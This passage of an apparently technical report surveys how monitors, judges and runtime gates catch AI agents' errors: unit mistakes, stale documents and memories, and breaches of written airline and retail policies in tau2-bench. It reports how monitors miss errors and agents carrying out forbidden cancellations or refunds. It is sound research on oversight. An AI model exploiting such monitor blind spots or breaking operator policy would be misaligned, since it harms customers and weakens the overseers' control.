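Atta-Duncan notes that a schema checking only the answer's form could accept "3630 meters". Dimensional analysis would accept it too, since the question asks for a length. But the model wrote out its calculation in centimetres, so a monitor that tracks scales as SA4U does could flag the change to metres without carpentry knowledge.

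Scale errors also occur in translation. Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousands rather than thousands, so a translator often has to rescale the figure. In *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models* (2025), models translated such numbers correctly in an average of 81.9% of cases from English to Chinese and 78% from Chinese to English. The models included Llama 3.1, which is now old. Its larger version was better at large numbers but worse at ratios.

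An agent or judge that receives a wrong conversion may not notice it. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted faulty unit conversions in the middle of models' reasoning. GPT-4o-mini relied on a planted error and gave a final answer of 9,600 seconds, whereas Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mistral Large were largely unaffected. Models often rechecked their work after a planted arithmetic error but frequently didn't comment on unit errors. The results for units are less certain because many of the questions didn't say which unit the answer should be in.

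Judges may also have trouble checking quantities against limits. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models to compare quantities such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. Accuracy fell when the two quantities were close. The errors suggest that the models weigh the numbers and the units separately instead of converting both quantities to a common unit. A judge that works this way would be least reliable when a dose is given in grams, the permitted maximum is in milligrams, and the two amounts are close.

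### Unit errors in simulation scripts

Scientific software often leaves units out of individual values. In a script for LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms, one line near the top sets the units for all later lines, which give numbers without units.

*Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan, 2026) tested eight models, ranging from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, by having each write LAMMPS scripts for three tasks, ten times per task. In the hardest task, a block of niobium hits a target at 2 km/s. The script had to give speeds in ångströms per picosecond. One ångström per picosecond is 100 m/s, so the correct value was 20. Models frequently wrote 2000, apparently using metres per second. LAMMPS would read that as 200 km/s, a hundred times too fast.

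The researchers don't report how many scripts had this error. Of the 80 scripts for the hardest task, 48 passed a syntax check, 13 ran and only one was fully correct. Unit errors were one of several causes of failure, including wrong geometry and wrongly specified forces between atoms, so the single success is weak evidence of how common unit errors were.

Holbrook and colleagues then gave two Claude models their automated checks, which cover syntax and a short trial run, to use while writing scripts. Five of the six resulting scripts were correct. The sixth, by Claude Sonnet 4.6, multiplied the size of the simulated box by the spacing between atoms one extra time. This made the box 3.3 times too long in each direction, or about 36 times too large by volume. The script passed every automated check, and only an expert's review found the error.

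Better models may make this problem more prominent. The share of scripts that passed the syntax check rose from 74% for models released before 2026 to 91% for later ones, but none of the later models wrote a correct script for the hardest task without the tool. *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (Baresi, Bianculli and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar change in programs for quantum computing. More capable models produced fewer crashes, and a larger share of their failures were inaccurate numbers. The researchers could detect these because they had a conventional program that calculated the right answer. A monitor that only counts crashes would miss a growing share of failures.

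An operator without a reference could ask the model the same question in different units and compare the answers, which is a kind of metamorphic test. Atta-Duncan tried this with three versions of each question, which also varied how the numbers were written. The answers disagreed in 122 of 1,200 cases, but the method's final answer was right in 121 of those. The three versions produced extra mistakes, and the set contained few real errors. Rewording the questions without changing the numbers led to only 15 disagreements. The test might do better on a set with more errors, such as Mistral's board problems, but an operator would have to measure that first.

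### Medical records without units

Medical records show how much a monitor can achieve by inferring units from values. *Harmonizing units and values of quantitative data elements* (Bradwell, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2022) used laboratory data from the National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C), a US research project. The data contained over 3.1 billion records from 55 organisations, and 41% of the records lacked units.

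For each of 52 variables, the researchers chose a standard unit, wrote formulas to convert other units into it and had clinicians review the formulas. They then removed any converted value that fell outside an accepted range. If an organisation had left out the unit for a test, they compared its results with those of the other organisations using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every number *x*, this test calculates the share of each set of results that is at or below *x*. The test statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. A small difference suggests that both sets are in the same unit.

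Bradwell and colleagues harmonized 88.1% of the values in this way and assigned units to 78.2% of the records that lacked them. The second figure includes any records that were assigned the wrong unit.

The method works well because it uses many records at once. Suppose, as before, that adults' weights have a median of 75 kg and a spread of *σ* = 0.25. If a clinic enters every weight in pounds, the largest difference between its shares and the reference shares is about 0.89. If the weights were in kilograms, only about 5% of samples of 20 would show a difference above 0.29. So 20 records are enough to identify the clinic's unit, although a single record often isn't.

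But the test assumes that all of a clinic's records are in the same unit. If one nurse at a clinic that uses kilograms occasionally enters pounds, the distribution barely changes. The test would still show that the clinic uses kilograms, and the few wrong weights would stay in the data.

Another difficulty is that a small unit error can look like a real difference between groups of patients. If the wrong unit changes every value by 10%, the largest difference is about 0.15, which a few hundred records are enough to detect. But a clinic whose patients really are 10% heavier would produce the same difference. More records would make it more certain that the clinic's values differ from the reference, but wouldn't make the cause any clearer.

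Illness can also make correct values look wrong. *Developing a common data model approach for DISCOVER CKD* describes a study of people with chronic kidney disease whose data contained up to six units for creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood. Where the unit was missing, the researchers chose the one that best fitted the distribution of the values. A creatinine result of "10" is normal in milligrams per litre but a sign of kidney failure in milligrams per decilitre. Milligrams per litre is far more likely in most groups of patients, but both units are plausible for people with chronic kidney disease.

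A rule that corrects values automatically can hide an emergency. *Thyroid Function, Inflammation, and HDL-Cholesterol in Women with Acne* (2026) interpreted a fasting glucose of 45 as 4.5 mmol/L with the decimal point left out, and converted it to 81 mg/dL, which is normal. That is a reasonable guess for women being treated for acne, but 45 mg/dL is also a possible result and is dangerously low. In an emergency department, the same rule could record a normal glucose for a patient who needs sugar immediately.

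### Checking a unit that the record does declare

A declared unit can be wrong, too. *Harmonizing Logical Observation Identifiers Names and Codes (LOINC) Codes and Units* (2026) cites research in which up to 14% of laboratory records in some systems had missing or inconsistent units. Software can treat "mg per day" and "mg per 24 hours" as the same unit, but this doesn't help if the unit is missing or wrong. Documentation doesn't always help either. In the British primary care records described in *Curating a longitudinal research resource using linked primary care EHR data*, units were rare and the data dictionaries were often unreliable.

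One remedy is to compare the unit with the code for the laboratory test, and the LOINC study uses each to correct the other. Suppose a code stands for the mass of glucose per volume of blood, but the unit is mmol/L, which counts molecules. The two have different dimensions, so at least one must be wrong. This use of dimensional analysis requires no assumption about which glucose values are normal. However, it can't show whether the code or the unit is wrong, and it would miss a weight in pounds labelled as kilograms.

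### When a monitor needs a declared unit

A monitor can catch a unit error from the values alone when the error produces numbers that no real case would, such as when grams are read as kilograms. It may also be able to identify the unit used in a batch of records from the values, provided that the source uses one unit throughout, the possible units differ by a large factor and the patients resemble those in the reference data. An operator can then determine the unit once, have an expert confirm it and apply it to every later record from that source.

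A monitor needs a declared unit to judge a single value that is plausible in more than one unit, such as a weight of "150", which could be in pounds or kilograms. It also needs one when unusual values matter most, as with low glucose or high creatinine, because a statistical check may discard or "correct" the results that require action. Where two quantities share a unit, the declaration must also specify what the value measures, as MAVLink does with its frames of reference.

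The person or device that took the measurement has to declare the unit. If the clinic's software adds "kg" to whatever a nurse types, the label doesn't show which unit the scale used. A form that requires the nurse to choose between pounds and kilograms is better, and a scale that sends the unit with the reading removes that choice. Where staff still enter units by hand, the monitor can compare the new weight with the one from the patient's last visit and ask for another weighing if the two are far apart.

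## Experiments with outdated documents, memories and decisions

A statement can become outdated without any change to its text. South's dosing table gave 1.5 mg per kg, and the copy in the search tool still gave that figure the day after the clinic withdrew the table. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) gives each document a validity interval, the period during which its recommendation holds. For a question about time *t*, a document is valid if *t* lies inside its interval and stale otherwise.

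To apply this definition, a monitor needs the date the interval ended and the date the question is about. A document's publication date shows, at best, only when the interval began, and few authors know in advance when someone will withdraw what they write.

An agent can rely on something outdated in four ways:

- The model learned a fact in training that has since changed.
- The agent retrieves a document that another has replaced.
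- The agent's memory holds a note from an earlier session that no longer applies.
- The agent decides on current facts, but they change before anyone carries out the decision.

### Outdated knowledge in the model

Ahmed and colleagues tested 12 models on medical advice that official sources had reversed. The models answered 88% to 100% of questions correctly when the reversal was years old. Accuracy on recent reversals ranged from 61% for Qwen2.5-7B to 90% for DeepSeek-V3. The two sets contain different questions, so the recent ones may also be harder for other reasons.

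Uncertainty scores can miss outdated knowledge, as they miss other errors that a model makes consistently. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that signals such as semantic entropy mix up uncertainty, falsehood and refusal, and that none of these signals isolates outdated knowledge.

The usual remedy is to give the model a current document. When Ahmed and colleagues did so, each of six open models correctly answered at least 86 of the 87 questions about recent medical reversals. But this only helps if the document is current.

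### One outdated document

The full benchmark has 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and the policies of online platforms. Each item has a question, the current answer, the former answer and a short document supporting each answer. Ahmed and colleagues first asked every question without a document and kept those the model answered correctly. They then added the outdated document and counted how often the model's answer became wrong. The table shows the range across four Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

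| Field | Correct answers that one outdated document overturned |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 66–91% |
| Law | 20–62% |
| Platform policy | 41–54% |
| Software | 17–35% |

Larger models were not consistently more resistant. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 gave up 74 of the 83 medical answers it had got right.

The figures in the table partly reflect the models' tendency to follow instructions, because the prompt called the document the "most current" and told the model to follow it over prior knowledge if the two conflicted. With a neutral heading and no such instruction, the outdated document overturned 30% of correct medical answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 37% from Qwen2.5-7B. Adding the instruction raised these rates to 66% and 75%. Operators often tell agents to rely on retrieved documents to keep them from making things up, but this instruction also makes an outdated document more harmful.

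Ahmed and colleagues then tested whether models can tell when a document applies. For 50 reversals, they showed a model the same old document twice and changed only the date of the question, so that the document was valid in one case and outdated in the other. The table shows how much more often the model gave the old answer when it was still right than when it was outdated. A perfect score is 100 points.

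| Model | Dates only | Plus a sentence on when the advice stopped applying | Plus the same information in a small table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

Someone who reads guidance from 2015 and a question about 2025 can't tell from the dates alone whether the guidance changed in between. The low scores in the "dates only" column therefore don't prove that the models reason badly about time. Once the larger models had information about the change, they applied it almost perfectly, so they mostly lacked domain knowledge.

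A model that flags every old document isn't much help either. When Ahmed and colleagues asked a Llama model whether medical recommendations were current, giving it the date of each source, it labelled all 87 outdated ones as superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones.

### Memories that no longer hold

An agent that works with the same person for months stores notes about them, and later remarks can make those notes obsolete. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which the user never says that an earlier statement is no longer true. In one, a user says they cycle to work every day and later mentions a broken leg. The researchers placed the two conversations among unrelated ones, in histories of up to 150,000 tokens.

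They asked three questions about each scenario. For the cyclist, they asked directly whether the user still commutes by bike, requested a maintenance plan for the bike as if the user still did, and simply requested a commuting plan for the week. A language model graded the responses and agreed with human graders in 95.8% of cases.

| System | Asked directly | Question assumes the old fact | Everyday request |
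|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem, a memory system | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMEM, the researchers' prototype | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% |

Models often recognised that a fact was outdated when asked directly, but accepted the same fact when a question was based on it. An operator who checks an agent's memory with direct questions would therefore overestimate how safely it acts. Newer models may score higher.

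The problem began when LightMem stored the new information. It found the matching old note among its three closest entries 60.5% of the time, but classified only 3.3% of those notes as needing an update. Retrieval was a smaller obstacle. When the question assumed the old fact, LightMem retrieved the newer conversation in 77.5% of cases, but the response still failed in 99% of those.

CUPMEM makes this decision as soon as new information arrives. A language model reviews the old notes that the information might affect, including notes on related topics, and either keeps, retires or replaces each one or marks the matter as unknown. The agent can then use only the notes that remain active. CUPMEM raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, though Gemini 3.1 Pro handled everyday requests better without any memory system.

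Some of the scenarios have debatable answers. In one, a user recorded as living in Portland finds a scorpion in their boot during dry heat, and the benchmark's expected answer is that they have moved away. They could be on holiday, so a sensible assistant might ask before changing its notes.

These errors leave evidence in the agent's history, unlike the error with the withdrawn table. A monitor could catch many of them by comparing the two conversations, which takes only common sense. The low scores largely reflect what Xu calls unused signal.

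### A rule that retires old facts

Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, takes this decision away from the language model. MemStrata, a memory system made by Yadav's company, applies a fixed rule when a new statement arrives. Suppose it already holds "the dose of the drug is 1.5 mg per kg" and receives "the dose of the drug is 1.0 mg per kg":

1. It checks whether the new text repeats a stored text exactly, and drops it if so.
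2. It splits the statement into a subject (the drug), a relation (dose per kg) and an object (1.0 mg).
3. It looks for an active fact with the same subject and relation, and finds the one whose object is 1.5 mg.
4. Because the objects differ, it records an end date for the old fact, links it to its replacement and makes the new fact active.
5. When a question arrives, it retrieves only active facts.

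If the objects match, the system treats the new statement as a repetition. If it has no fact with that subject and relation, it adds the statement as a new fact. The system keeps the old dose on file but no longer passes it to the model that answers questions.

Ordinary retrieval ranks texts by their similarity to the question, so it can't separate the two doses. Changing one number alters a sentence less than rewording it does, and in Yadav's sample of 98 pairs of statements, contradictions were on average slightly more similar to the original (0.81) than restatements were (0.80).

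Yadav compared MemStrata with ordinary retrieval on four small sets of software facts that had each changed once, such as settings and version numbers. MemStrata answered 95% to 100% of questions correctly, compared with 20% to 43% for ordinary retrieval. Much of this gap arose because the model with ordinary retrieval often didn't answer, and on one set it attempted only 6 of 20 questions. When Yadav told the models to answer every question, ordinary retrieval answered 63% to 85% correctly and gave the outdated value in 15% to 40% of cases. MemStrata gave the outdated value in 0% to 3% of cases.

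The rule works only if the system recognises that two statements are about the same thing. In these sets, the old and new sentences were identical except for one value, and MemStrata matched about 97% of them. On messier text, the rate fell to about 44%. The rule also assumes that a subject can have only one value for a relation at a time. "The patient takes metformin" shouldn't replace "the patient takes lisinopril", because a patient can take both.

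A more basic assumption is that the latest statement reports the latest change. A follow-up paper, *When Old Facts Return* (Yadav, 2026), tested this assumption with 130 changes taken from software fixes. MemStrata answered 98.5% of questions correctly after receiving each old statement and then its replacement. When it received the old statements again, as if an agent had reopened an old file, accuracy fell to 10.8%. Ordinary retrieval scored 53.1% in the same test.

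Yadav then added a guard that stops a retired value from becoming active again just because it reappears. This restored accuracy to 97.7%, but the guard would also block a genuine return to the old value. If the clinic found that 1.0 mg per kg was too little and reinstated 1.5, the memory would keep the wrong dose. Yadav proves that no fixed rule can distinguish a mere reappearance from a genuine return using only the values and their order, since the sequence is 1.5, 1.0, 1.5 in both cases. The memory also needs a record of who changed the dose and when, from a source with the authority to change it.

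Many changes don't fit the rule. The 130 cases came from a pool of 707 software fixes. An automated filter rejected the other 577 because it couldn't reduce them to a clean replacement of one value with another. Most of the rejected fixes seem to have changed how a program works, although the labels behind that estimate are unreliable.

### Decisions that events overtake

An agent can check every fact when it makes a decision, and the decision can still be wrong by the time someone acts on it. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that chooses a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40, the grid operator announces work on a substation from 19:50. The work will cut the power to the restaurant's district, but the notice names only the substation.

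Let *a* be the time between the last check of a fact and the decision, and *g* the time between the decision and the action. If the fact changes at a constant average rate *λ*, the probability that it still holds at the time of the action is

e^(−*λ*(*a* + *g*)).

Checking the fact at the moment of the decision makes *a* zero, but *g* remains, so the probability can't exceed e^(−*λg*). Suppose an agent plans a dose a week ahead and the clinic replaces its dosing table once a year on average. Even if the agent checks the table perfectly on the day it decides, there is still a 1.9% chance that the table changes before the patient takes the dose. If the plan depends on 20 facts that change independently at that rate, the chance that at least one changes is 32%.

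To reduce this risk, a system has to keep checking for news after the decision. Merimi and colleagues' system stores each decision with the facts behind it and sends relevant notices to the model while it can still change the decision. The researchers tested this on 128 invented decisions, half of which should have changed. Some of the relevant notices named the chosen option, while others used another name for it or mentioned something it depended on, like the substation.

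| Notices the model received | Share of decisive notices delivered | Claude Sonnet 4.6 correct | Qwen3-235B correct | Ministral 8B correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Those matching the text of the decision | 62% | 78.9% | 60.2% | 55.5% |
| Those matching conditions written in advance | 92% | 91.4% | 64.1% | 61.7% |
| Those matching all background facts | 100% | 93.0% | 61.7% | 54.7% |
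| All | 100% | 91.4% | 56.2% | 56.2% |

The result in the first row follows from the setup, because a model that receives no news keeps every decision and so is right on the half that should stand. For the advance conditions in the third row, Claude described events that would spoil the plan at the time of the decision. These conditions caught most of the indirect notices and few irrelevant ones, but they depended on background facts that linked the restaurant to its district and the district to the substation.

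The weaker models often changed decisions that should have stood. When they received only notices about the chosen option and the things connected to it, Qwen3-235B and Ministral 8B abandoned every plan for which the disruption would end before the activity began, while Claude kept all of them. A simple rule that compares the times might prevent some of these errors. On a different set of 75 decisions, Merimi and colleagues removed any notice of a disruption that would start after the activity, and Qwen3-235B's accuracy rose from 85.3% to 92.0%, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

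A monitor that scores an answer only once, when the agent produces it, would miss all these cases. To catch them, it would need to know what the decision depends on and check the decision again before someone acts on it.

### Do judges notice an outdated source?

No published experiment seems to have tested a groundedness checker on answers that faithfully follow an outdated document, so the claim that one would pass the dose from the withdrawn table is an inference. Published descriptions of these tools support it. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) states that its detector checks whether the given evidence supports the content, not whether the content is true. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) acknowledges that its detector can miss errors that incorrect source passages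 consistently support.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) tested LLM judges in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* They used RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards, because the publisher records which ones replace which. For each of 48 replacements, they wrote an incorrect answer that cited the old document after it had been replaced. They also wrote correct answers for comparison. Some cited the same old document for a date when it was still in force, and others cited an old document that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

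When the judges had the titles, dates and summaries of both documents, GPT-5.5 caught 46 of the 48 errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 43, Claude Opus 4.5 caught 37 and Gemma 4 26B caught 31. Each also wrongly flagged 6 to 9 of the 48 documents that a newer one had updated but not replaced. In every case, the two documents had nearly identical titles, so the judges may have treated similar titles as a sign that the newer document replaced the older one.

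This task was easier than spotting the withdrawn table because the judge was given the newer document. In a pilot with 24 replacements, Shah and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.5 with only the old document. Its rate of correct alarms exceeded its rate of false alarms on earlier dates by 25 percentage points, compared with 71 points when it had both documents. Guessing would give a difference of 0. RFCs are public and many are decades old, so the judge could have learned some of the replacements in training, which wasn't possible with the clinic's table.

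An operator might help the judge by giving it a register of which documents have been replaced. With a correct register, each of the four judges caught at least 47 of the 48 errors, but a simple lookup would have caught all of them. Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the entries, so the register listed 24 replaced documents as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 errors involving these documents each judge caught. The judges could see both documents throughout.

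| Judge | No register | Register with the entry missing | Same register, with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The incomplete register made all the judges worse at catching errors that they could often find by reading the documents. Changing the entry from "in force" to the accurate "no replacement recorded" recovered few of the lost catches. The warning helped three of the judges, but their false alarms rose again, so they seem to have gone back to relying on the documents instead of weighing them against the register. The samples were small and came from one collection, though the result held when the researchers deleted a different half of the entries.

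The register also prevented false alarms, since it correctly showed that the updated documents were still in force. An operator with a register could use the lookup for the replacements it lists and have the judge compare the documents without seeing the register. The judge could then still find entries missing from the register, but it would raise some false alarms. Shah and colleagues didn't test this arrangement.

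### What generic signals catch, and where age misleads

Some outdated sources leave signs that a monitor can detect without domain knowledge. If South's search tool still returns the withdrawn table because the nightly job that copies new files has failed, the job's log contains an error. A monitor that reads the log could flag every answer based on that copy, but the error isn't in the agent's trace, so the operator has to connect the log to the trace. If the job ran properly but nobody removed the old table from the folder it copies, the log shows a success.

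A conflict between two sources is another useful sign. If the search returns both dosing tables, a monitor can detect that one gives 1.5 mg per kg and the other 1.0. The conflict alone doesn't show which table is right, or whether one is for adults and the other for children. Counting the sources that give each dose doesn't show which is right either, because old copies can outnumber the new one.

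Timestamps are the easiest way to spot outdated documents, and they help on average. Ahmed and colleagues tested a method that ranks retrieved documents partly by date, on sets with one current document and two outdated ones. With this method, the share of correct answers that became wrong fell by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. The benefit was small when dates were missing, and wrong dates could push an outdated document to the top of the ranking.

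How likely a document is to be outdated depends on its age and on how often its contents change. Suppose a clinic's price list changes once a week on average and each of its dosing tables once every two years, with changes equally likely at any time. After 30 days without an update, a copy of the price list has a 99% chance of being outdated, and a copy of a dosing table has a 4% chance. Even after a year, the copy of the dosing table is more likely than not to be current. A single age limit for all documents would therefore miss outdated price lists or flag current dosing tables, and choosing a limit for each type of document takes some knowledge of the field.

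Even with the right age limit, a document's age shows only how likely it is to be outdated. The conversion factor of 0.45359237 kg to the pound dates from 1959 and is still correct. A dosing table that the clinic issued yesterday and corrected this morning is outdated, but a monitor that checks only age would rate it as more reliable than almost any other file.

Preferring the newest document can also produce errors. *RAG System for Supporting Japanese Litigation Procedures* (2025) gives the example of a medical negligence trial, where the court may have to apply the medical knowledge from the time the doctor acted. An answer based on today's guidelines would hold the doctor to advice that didn't yet exist. In *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) describe a similar error with statutes, where models use a newer provision although an older version governs the case.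 To prevent this, they extract the date of the events from the question and search only the versions of the law in force on that date.

A monitor can apply the same test to an agent's sources. *AuditKIT* (2026), a toolkit for evaluating AI systems, includes a check that every retrieved document was current on the date of the decision. The check uses no language model and can return "unknown". It relies on a versioned snapshot of the document collection, so it would catch the withdrawn table at South only if someone had recorded the withdrawal in that snapshot.

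## Trials of monitors that enforce written domain rules

Organisations write many rules for their agents, including the rule that an agent may use only documents in force. If an airline's customer-service agent insults a passenger or reveals another passenger's passport number, anyone can see the breach by reading the message. But if the agent refunds a ticket five hours after the refund window for that fare closed, the message "Your refund has been processed" reads the same as it would for a passenger entitled to the money. To detect this breach, a monitor needs the fare, the time of booking and the airline's rule.

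### General models as policy checkers

Policy classifiers such as Llama Guard mainly screen for the first kind of breach, and their lists of unsafe content don't include late refunds. An operator could instead give a general language model the airline's policy and have it judge each action.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, audited a judge of this kind on tau2-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Advani used. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the conversation and the relevant policy clauses for 159 changes that agents had made to bookings and orders, and compared its verdicts with those of a hand-written program. The two disagreed on 77 changes. In 30 cases, the judge was wrong about a fact that could be checked against the transcript. Four times it decided that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation window. In 43 cases, the two read the policy differently,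 for example on whether one "yes" from a customer covers several changes. The program was wrong in three cases, one of which involved a refund to a card that the policy didn't permit. One case remained unresolved.

These figures don't measure the judge's overall accuracy, because the sample contained an unusually high share of suspected violations and the researchers examined only the disagreements. Newer models may also make fewer of these mistakes. But this judge had both the rule and the facts, unlike one that sees only the withdrawn dosing table, so its 30 errors are what Xu calls unused signal.

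### From a sentence to a verdict

A program that compares two times doesn't mistake 23 hours for more than 24. But someone first has to turn the policy into a program. Suppose an airline has the rule "Passengers can get a refund on a basic-economy ticket only within 24 hours of booking." It becomes a runtime check in five steps:

1. A person or a language model picks this sentence out of the policy as a rule to enforce.
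2. They translate it into a condition: block the refund of ticket *r* if fare(*r*) = basic economy and now − booked(*r*) > 24 hours.
3. They attach the condition to the tools that pay refunds.
4. When the agent calls one of these tools, the monitor reads the ticket's fare and booking time from the airline's records, and the current time from a clock.
5. The monitor evaluates the condition and either lets the call run or blocks it and gives the agent the reason.

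If a passenger booked at 10:00 on 3 May and the agent tries to refund the ticket at 15:00 on 4 May, the monitor blocks the call because 29 hours have passed. The table shows how each step could fail.

| Step | Possible error | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the rule | Nobody turns the sentence into a rule | Every late refund passes |
| Translate | "24 hours" becomes "by the end of the next day" | A ticket booked at 00:30 stays refundable for 47.5 hours |
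| Attach | The rule covers the refund tool but not the cancellation tool, which also pays refunds | The agent can still pay a late refund by cancelling |
| Read the values | The monitor reads a booking time of 10:00 in Singapore as 10:00 UTC | A 31-hour-old booking appears to be 23 hours old, and the refund passes |
| Act on the verdict | The agent repeats the blocked call until it runs out of turns | The airline pays no late refund, but the passenger gets no help |

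It also matters where a monitor gets the values it checks. In one tau2-bench task, a customer gives a false time to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found that agents handled this task correctly in all 16 runs when a program checked the database before each cancellation, and in at most one of 16 runs without that check.

Two versions of the same rule can behave differently when a value is missing. If the record has no booking time, "block if more than 24 hours have passed" lets a refund through, but "allow only if at most 24 hours have passed" stops it. Yu and colleagues therefore prefer the second form for their system's rules about confirmation and authorisation.

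### Well-formed rules with the wrong meaning

Translating written rules into a formal language is the step with the most evidence of trouble. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and concludes that language models usually write formal rules with correct syntax but often get the meaning wrong. Its main figures come from Planetarium, a benchmark in which models translate descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. GPT-4o's translations were well formed in 96.1% of cases and correct in 24.8%. The best model trained for the task reached 34.2%. These percentages may not carry over to company policies, because planning problems differ from refund rules and GPT-4o is an old model.

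In NOMOS, a system by Yu and colleagues, an open model with 26 billion parameters reads a policy and proposes rules, using a list of conditions that people have already programmed. A second program then looks for rules that can't work. It found 29 among 79 proposed airline rules and 7 among 53 retail rules. One retail rule blocked every tool, including the two that check identity, until the customer had proved their identity, so no customer could have got past it. When the researchers switched off the second program's checks on another set of proposals, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules couldn't work.

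The second program needs only the descriptions of the tools and conditions, so it can't check whether a working rule matches the policy. A telephone company's policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model turned this into a rule that blocked payment requests whenever a bill was overdue, which is the only time an agent should send one. Yu and colleagues caught the mistake by applying the rule to recorded runs. It would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in the successful ones.

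A replay is less likely to expose a rule that is wrong only in unusual cases. The airline policy says "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", and the resulting rule blocked every use of the tool that changes flights. But passengers also need that tool to change cabin, which the policy allows even in basic economy. The hand-written reference rules contained the same mistake, so the two sets agreed on all 228 airline calls that the generated rules refused, and comparing them couldn't reveal it. The researchers found the mistake when they examined refusals that a language-model judge had disputed.

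A monitor can also lack a rule that the written policy contains. The retail policy restricts which card or account can receive a refund, but NOMOS produced no rule for it, and the hand-written checker initially missed a breach of this restriction. The audit exposed this gap and another in the rules on exchanges. After the researchers added both rules to the checker, the measured rate of violations under NOMOS's protection rose from 3.3% to 6.9%. The agents' behaviour was the same, but the first figure had left out violations of these two rules.

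More powerful logic doesn't remove these problems. According to *VERAFI* (2025), Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks use a language model to translate a policy into SMT-LIB, a format for programs that solve logical constraints. Each formal rule comes with a version in ordinary language that a reviewer can compare with the policy. The solver can establish what follows from the translated rule, but not whether the translation is right.

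Testing the translation on a few examples may not reveal an error either. *LEANGUARD* (2026) cites research on wrong translations that leave a solver's verdict unchanged. The "end of the next day" version of the refund rule gives the correct verdict for a ticket booked 23 hours ago and for one booked three days ago. Only a test with a ticket booked the day before, more than 24 hours ago, exposes the error.

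### Programs that check tool calls

Reddy and colleagues tested four hand-written gates on 50 airline tasks from tau2-bench. A gate is a short program that examines a proposed tool call and the current database before the call runs. The benchmark's airline tools carry out forbidden cancellations without returning an error, and 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failures left the database in the wrong state without any tool error.

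The gates raised the share of tasks completed from 29.6% to 42.0%. Repeating the test with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. Blocking an action can raise the completion rate because a forbidden cancellation would make the final database wrong, while stopping it gives the agent another chance. On the 26 tasks where a gate intervened, the completion rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose by 5 points, which could be due to chance.

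Reddy and colleagues also compared each block with the benchmark's reference solution and counted the block as correct if the solution did not make the blocked change. They did this for the four gates and a fifth they had tried and left out. The last column shows how the completion rate changed when they removed one gate from the set of five.

| What the gate checks | Blocks | Correct blocks | Effect of removing it |
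|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the policy allows the cancellation | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| Whether the agent has read the record it is changing | 90 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage allowance and charges | 42 | 5% | +3 points |
| Changes to basic-economy bookings (left out) | 18 | 83% | +6 points |
| Changes to the number of passengers | 9 | 100% | +4 points |

The cancellation gate was the only one whose removal lowered the completion rate, though some of these small changes may be due to chance. The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42. A program applies a badly written rule as consistently as a good one, so an operator has to measure each rule's accuracy separately.

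The gates also helped GPT-5.2, which completed 71.6% of tasks with them and 61.2% without. The researchers ran this test only once, and the gain was barely distinguishable from chance. Gates didn't help in retail, where the tools already reject many forbidden calls. The completion rate on eight retail tasks fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, partly because a faulty gate blocked corrected calls. When an operator controls the tool, building the rule into it may be simpler than adding a monitor.

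Yu and colleagues tested their generated rules on the same airline tasks and on 114 retail tasks, with the open model Gemma 4 26B as the agent. They used the separate hand-written rules to check for violations.

| | Airline, no gate | Airline, gate | Retail, no gate | Retail, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that broke a rule | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
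| Tasks completed without breaking a rule | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The small fall in completed retail tasks could be due to chance. The retail gain in the last row is 6.8 points if the policy requires a new "yes" from the customer for every change, as Yu and colleagues read it, but 0.7 if one "yes" covers all the changes an agent has announced. The airline gain remains under either reading.

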